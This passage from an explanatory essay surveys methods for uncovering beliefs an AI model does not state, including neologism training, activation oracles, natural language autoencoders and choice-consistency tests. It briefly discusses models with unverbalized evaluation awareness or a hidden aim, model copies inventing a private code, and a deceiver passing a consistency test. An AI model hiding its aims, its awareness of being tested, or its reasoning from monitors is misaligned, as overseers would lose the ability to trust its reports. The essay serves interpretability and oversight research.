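"Reversible" is an ordinary word, so the researcher can describe most of the pattern in the file example. Now suppose, in another invented case, that she shows the assistant ten news stories and asks, for each one, whether it would trust a newspaper that wrote that way. It says yes to stories 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9 and no to the rest, and gives the same answers in a fresh conversation. If it answered at random, with yes and no equally likely, the chance of all ten answers matching would be 1 in 1,024. But nobody can see what the five approved stories have in common.

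The assistant may be reacting to something trivial in the wording. It may be combining several ordinary reasons, such as a dislike of anonymous sources and of long sentences. Or it may be following a single condition that nobody has a word for. Consistent answers about the same ten stories fit all three possibilities, so the researcher needs new stories.

She could measure many features of 200 stories, including length and the position of each quotation, and have a computer find a rule that predicts the assistant's answers. She would then test the rule on 50 new stories. If it predicted the assistant's answers for 44 of them, the assistant would be following a stable pattern, even if the rule was too complicated to explain. If it predicted only about half, there might be no such pattern, or she might have measured the wrong features.

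To compare the rule with a description in words, colleagues then study the 200 answers, write the best description they can, and use it to predict the same 50. If they get 31 right, the description misses a good deal of what the rule captures. Someone may write a better description later, so the gap measures the descriptions people have tried rather than the limits of language. The researcher can test whether the pattern combines ordinary reasons by rewriting stories, changing only one feature at a time.

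As in Hofweber's reply, English can already express the pattern in the ten original stories by pointing to examples, with a phrase like "newspapers that write like stories 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9". The test can therefore work around a missing word, but it doesn't show that the assistant has a belief that no language could express.

### Limits of the test

Trott's point about text-only tests applies here too, since a researcher can describe only the differences she has words for. Showing examples, such as the "brindled" stories or a picture of a unicorn, helps, but only if some text or image shows the difference.

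Her descriptions also leave most of the world open. In Carnap's formal work, each world settles every simple statement in a chosen language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* calls these worlds state-descriptions. By comparison, "the deletion is reversible and the owner knows" settles only two facts. The model has to assume the rest, and its assumptions may differ between contexts. For instance, it might assume that the file belongs to a customer when acting as an agent, but that it is an old holiday photo when answering a plain question. The researcher may then mistake a change in these assumptions for a change of opinion. Stating more facts in each description reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

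Necessary truths cause a different difficulty. "Seven is a prime number" and "The square root of 2 is irrational" are true in every possible world, so both have the same pattern of answers, yes in every world. Kaplan notes that different contents share an intension if they agree in every circumstance. He preferred to picture propositions as having parts, somewhat like sentences, which would distinguish the two, but a record of yes and no answers contains no such parts. The researcher can ask about a mathematical belief directly if the model can put it into a sentence, but the pattern doesn't help identify a belief the model can't put into words. Basic moral principles would raise the same problem if, as some philosophers think, they hold in every possible world.

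Even when the pattern is informative, the yes answers may not express the model's opinion. Carnap's robot could read a card describing liquid iron at 60 °F, which the laws of physics rule out, and work out what followed from the description. A language model may instead rely on real facts about iron, refuse to consider the case, or treat the question as the start of a story and answer as a character in it. To check for role-play, the researcher can ask about the same worlds with and without a story around them. If the answers change, she should treat the story as another context. If they stay the same, role-play is less likely, though the model could be playing the same part both times.

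Stable answers may also be generic, as Blandfort and Pawar found when models predicted their own behaviour. The researcher can check by giving other models the same questions. If they all produce much the same table, it is poor evidence that this model has access to anything specific to itself. The opinion may still be the model's own, just as someone's belief that Paris is in France is her own even though nearly everyone shares it. The table also would not show whether an assistant that approves only of reversible deletions would check for a backup before deleting a file.

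## New words, decoders and choices as evidence of belief

A table of yes and no answers can show a belief that the assistant has no word for, but it records only what the assistant says when asked. If the assistant never states a belief in any form, a researcher could look for other evidence by teaching the model a new word and asking what it means, using a second model to translate the first model's activations into sentences, or inferring the belief from the model's choices.

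### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, without changing anything else in it. A model starts by turning each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers created a new token, c, and adjusted only its embedding:

choose E_c to minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻), with all other weights fixed.

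Here x is a request containing the new word, y⁺ is a response with the behaviour the word should stand for, and y⁻ is an ordinary response. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to give y⁺ and less likely to give y⁻. The requests ended with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. For one word, the researchers produced the y⁺ responses by telling a model to answer in a single sentence. The training data never defined the word.

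The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant, which they call self-verbalisation. For a word trained on wrong answers, Gemma described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, they used plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with Gemma's description of it and measured whether the responses changed in the same way:

score = (result with the description − ordinary result) / (result in the training examples − ordinary result).

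A score of 100% means that the description changed Gemma's behaviour as much as the training examples called for.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
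| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote each long description by combining Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word into one instruction. The questions contained the phrase that triggers the behaviour, so Gemini could sometimes base the instruction on how Gemma behaved in its answers instead of on its description of the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

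The synonyms are weaker evidence, because each new word started with the embedding of an ordinary word, and some of the synonyms fit that ordinary word better than the behaviour. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma offered "exact", "precise" and "identical". The word for using "like" started as "single", and Gemma offered "solitary" and "lone". Part of what Gemma reported may therefore have come from the starting embedding rather than the training.

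Some odd synonyms worked anyway. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms of a word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2, so this score is

(15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = 0.65, or 65%.

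The same request reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it has this effect on models but would puzzle a person.

A description can therefore pass the plug-in test without informing a human reader. Suppose a researcher trains the word "brindled" on the stories that the assistant rejects, and the assistant defines it as "salted". If a fresh copy of the assistant rejects the same stories when told to avoid salted ones, the definition passes the test, but the reader still doesn't know what is wrong with the Herald.

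The experiments show that examples alone can give a model a word for something that is hard to define. In one test, the word stood for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to its usual answer, a property with no ordinary name. When the request included the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt included five examples instead. Adding such a word is what Pruss calls a strong extension of a language, because the word gets its meaning from examples rather than a definition.

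However, the researchers chose the examples, so the word stands for a distinction they selected rather than one they found among the model's beliefs. Gemma could also read the new words but not write them, because the researchers did not add them to the tokens it can produce. An assistant taught this way could follow the instruction "avoid brindled stories", but it could not answer "because it was brindled" when asked to explain a choice. Even if it could, the answer might be a guess. The method can show that a model responds to a distinction it had no word for, but not whether the model uses that distinction when it explains itself.

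### Turning activations into sentences

Decoders describe the model's activations directly, so no self-report is needed. They produce whole sentences, unlike the J-space lens, which produces separate words.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training tasks include working out the other model's instructions and predicting the text around an activation. These oracles are meant to put into words information that the activations carry but the text does not state.

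*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how researchers can ask such an oracle about a model's belief without the model having to say anything. The researchers took activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They then compared the oracle's scores for the two words, using both orders because an oracle may score the last option higher.

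The oracle's answer may still not describe a belief. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles invent details and give vague answers, and they may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. If the text looks like an exam, an oracle can infer from the text alone that the model believes it is being tested. The researcher's question also supplies the concepts "evaluation" and "deployment", so asking it cannot reveal a belief that the researcher has no words for.

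Natural language autoencoders need no question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced them in 2026. One copy of a model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to recover the activation. The verbaliser's reward is higher the closer the reconstruction ĥ comes to the original:

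reward = −‖h − ĥ‖².

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the company explains that it uses reconstruction as the test of a good explanation because nobody can check directly what an activation encodes. The usual measure of success is

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

For three Claude models, the share was about 60 to 80%. Each text consists of only four or five short fragments, and neither copy performs its task perfectly, so the remaining 20 to 40% does not measure beliefs that no words can express.

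### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an explanation can be false even when the activation is reconstructed accurately from it. They imagine an explanation that first says the activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then says the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the reconstruction score, and neither would replacing it with a false claim, as long as the new wording did not change the reconstruction.

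Instead of running their own experiment, Šekrst and Geld draw on one by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which seems to favour the method. But deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, so false claims also score higher when they are nearly right. All the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, not what the model was doing with it, so the experiment did not test the kind of claim that matters most for belief.

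*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how an explanation can be useful and unreliable at the same time. Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged the explanations in two tests. In one, it saw only the explanation and had to answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. In the other, it saw both the explanation and the original text, split the explanation into individual claims, and marked each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

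| Autoencoder released for | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

In one text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name first as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but a reader can still tell from the explanation that the text is about somebody's real name, which is enough to choose the right continuation.

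Lek and colleagues also trained three autoencoders of their own. As the reconstructions improved, the explanations carried more specific information, but false or unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of invented claims stayed flat during training. Both results are evidence against the idea that better reconstruction will make explanations more truthful.

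Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and its best one is the average of east and west, which is zero. That is also its best answer with no explanation, so its expected error is the same. Lek and colleagues built a version that rewards an explanation for narrowing down the possibilities. It kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

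Their figures concern claims about the text, so they do not show that three quarters of an autoencoder's claims about a model's beliefs are false. Nobody knows that rate, because for most beliefs there is nothing to check the explanation against. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore built tests with known answers, including whether the model had been misled by a hint and whether it had made something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but further training made it worse on some.

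Researchers can check an explanation by changing it. In one of the original experiments, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet and, according to the explanation, planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the running model. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The explanation had therefore identified a state that influenced the model's writing, whether or not "plan" is the right word for it.

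Šekrst and Geld suggest using this check routinely. If the decoder's explanation is that the assistant distrusts the Herald because of its weak fact-checking, a researcher could replace that reason with the way the Herald arranges quotations. If the reconstruction hardly changes, the autoencoder's score supports neither reason. If it does change, she can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the assistant's activations and see which stories the assistant then chooses.

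Decoders are most useful when a model has words for something but does not say it. In one test, an auditing agent with an autoencoder worked out why Marks and colleagues' model, which had a hidden aim, behaved as it did. The agent did this without seeing the training data, which auditors with earlier tools had needed.

Decoders help much less when the words are missing, because they also use human words. Training for reconstruction alone would not even guarantee readable words, since the two copies could invent a private code that worked perfectly but that no person could read. The developers prevent this by first training the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude and then penalising it for moving far from that style. They also tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations and found little sign of one. But the same penalty pushes the verbaliser to describe a state with no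 human equivalent using the nearest ordinary phrase. If that phrase were "careless reporting", it would look no different from a correct explanation. Without the penalty, a private code might express the state better, but nobody could read it.

### Training a model to report its own states

A decoder produces its own report, which the model under study normally never sees. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) instead trains a model to answer questions about its own computation. Proprioception is the sense that tells people where their limbs are. Many current models contain hundreds of small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Geiping asks, for example, which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right one time in 256. The text contains no clue to the answer,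 but a researcher with access to the model can look it up.

Geiping reports that models can learn to answer several kinds of questions like this without losing other abilities. The training has to use the model's current states, because its weights change during training and answers collected earlier describe an earlier version. The model can learn those old answers only by guessing from the text. Geiping contrasts this with work by Li and colleagues, who trained a model to predict the output of interpretability tools applied to a frozen model.

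These results suggest that training can give a model access to internal states that it could not report before. The model can report them by giving an expert's number, so it needs no new words. However, the method works because each answer can be checked against a known correct one, and nobody has a correct answer for why the assistant passed over the Herald. A state such as "expert 42 ranked highest" also isn't a belief, since it does not represent anything about newspapers as true or false.

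### A log of a model's thoughts

A list of active concepts, like the one the J-space lens produces, does not show what a model believes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) therefore proposes thought logging, a system that would record a model's attitudes over time, including what it believes, wants or merely supposes. An entry for a chess program might record that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a certain queen move winning. A more ambitious log would add the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it.

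A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes infinitely many of its consequences. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements or the most important attitudes.

The format comes from Lewis, who in 1974 considered how to work out the beliefs of a man called Karl. Each entry would record that Karl believes or desires, to a certain degree and at a certain time, what a given sentence expresses in a given context. The sentence could be in Karl's language or ours. Chalmers thinks that a log should also be able to include propositions that neither language can express. These might need new notation, which might still capture them imperfectly.

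He roughly describes what such notation could look like. A mouse's map of its surroundings is not much like a sentence, but a log could record it as a spatial structure or as the set of possible worlds that fit it. An entry for the assistant could contain a pattern of assent across described worlds. Such a log could record a belief that has no sentence, but it would inform a reader only if she could understand the notation or use it to predict what the model does. Existing decoders are far from producing such a log. They output sentences, and the reconstruction score does not test whether the model believes that "the Herald is unreliable" or is only considering it.

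### What a choice reveals about a stated belief

A model's choices provide evidence of its beliefs that does not depend on translating its activations. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether the probabilities a model states could be the beliefs it acts on. In one conversation, they give the model facts about a patient and ask how likely a disease is. In a separate conversation, they give it the same facts and ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. They know whether the patient had the disease but never tell the model.

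If the stated probability contains everything that the model takes into account about the disease, its decision should reveal nothing more about who is ill:

P(disease | stated probability, decision) = P(disease | stated probability).

This holds even if the stated probabilities are wrong, and the researchers do not need to know the model's preferences. How the model treats a 30% risk may depend on how cautious it is, and its choices may be partly random. But among patients with the same stated risk, it should be no more likely to diagnose those who are ill than those who are not.

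In a hypothetical case, a model states a 30% risk of a disease for each of 200 patients, and 60 of them turn out to have it. In the other conversation, the model diagnoses the disease in 100 of these patients and rules it out in the other 100. If its diagnoses depended only on the 30% estimate, about 30 patients in each group should have the disease. If instead 45 of the diagnosed patients have it and only 15 of the others do, the model used information about the patients that its 30% estimate left out.

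To measure the difference, predict each patient's outcome as a probability and average the squared errors. If everyone gets a prediction of 0.30, the error is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. If the two groups get 0.45 and 0.15, it is

(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 2 = 0.1875.

Knowing the decision reduces the error by (0.21 − 0.1875) / 0.21, or about 11%. For a model that acts only on its stated beliefs, the reduction should be zero.

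Yamin and colleagues applied this test to four medical tasks, with 200 cases each. They also tested whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The last column shows how many tasks had choices that clearly did.

| Model | Average reduction in error from knowing the decision | 95% interval | Choices clearly followed stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5% | 2 of 4 tasks |
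| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5% | 2 of 4 tasks |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1% | 3 of 4 tasks |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3% | 2 of 4 tasks |

A more sensitive statistical test found that the decision carried extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. There was generally little for the GPT-5 models and DeepSeek R1, and the most for Llama 4 Scout. The amount also varied by subject, with an average reduction of 16.3% for heart disease and 2.1% for children with fever. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are imperfect but useful summaries of what these models act on.

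The test shows that a report leaves something out, but not why. The model may be rounding. If it treats one patient as a 26% risk and another as a 34% risk, reports "30%" for both and diagnoses only the second, its answers are imprecise rather than false. Asking for a more precise number might reveal the difference. The model also gives the number and the decision in separate conversations, so it may form a different estimate in each.

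The extra information may not come from a belief about the outcome. Suppose the assistant states the same risk of error for every Herald story, then rejects mostly those with late quotations, and these turn out to need more corrections. The test would show that its choices carry information about errors, but the assistant may reject those stories only because readers tend not to finish them. Yamin and colleagues recognise that a preference correlated with the outcome looks the same as a belief about it, and they choose to count both as belief. A researcher using a stricter definition would have to look inside the model or vary the position of the quotations separately from the errors.

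Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A system that stated random probabilities and made random choices would satisfy the equation, although the test of direction is meant to catch such cases. A model that passed both tests would behave like a roughly rational decision-maker who held the stated beliefs, but a sufficiently skilled deceiver could behave the same way.

### Choosing on a preference before reporting it

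Yamin and colleagues could not say why the models' reports were incomplete. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied a case where they knew the right report, because they had trained the preferences into the model themselves. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between products such as washing machines, and gave each character random weights for five features, such as noise and price. A product's value to a character was

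U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where each x is a feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and each p is its weight. They trained Qwen3-32B only on the choices and never showed it the weights. Then they estimated the weights from its new choices and separately asked it to state them.

| Stage of training | Choices matched the trained weights | Stated weights matched the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.82 | 0.25 |
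| Later version | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both columns are correlations. The earlier version of the model already chose well but described its choices badly, even though the question named every feature and asked only for numbers. Training on more choices, with no examples of self-reports, fixed most of this problem. Missing vocabulary cannot explain the early failure, because the model used the same words throughout.

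The researchers then removed the trained changes layer by layer to find what had changed inside the model. The preferences appeared to sit five or six layers earlier in the later version. They suspect this is early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use the preferences. This explanation fits a result from the smaller Qwen3-14B, where training only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers led to more accurate reports than also training later layers.

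Atkinson and colleagues also compared which parts of the trained changes mattered for choosing with which parts mattered for reporting. Across 32 pairs of models, the similarity averaged 0.34 for pairs with accurate reports and 0.08 for the rest. So a researcher could get some indication of whether a report rests on the same cause as the choice without understanding the report. So far this works only for simple preferences that researchers have trained into a model on behalf of fictional characters. The assistant's preference for the Courier may have a more complicated origin. But the assistant too could act on the position of the quotations well before it could report doing so, even if the reader's question already contained the word "quotations".
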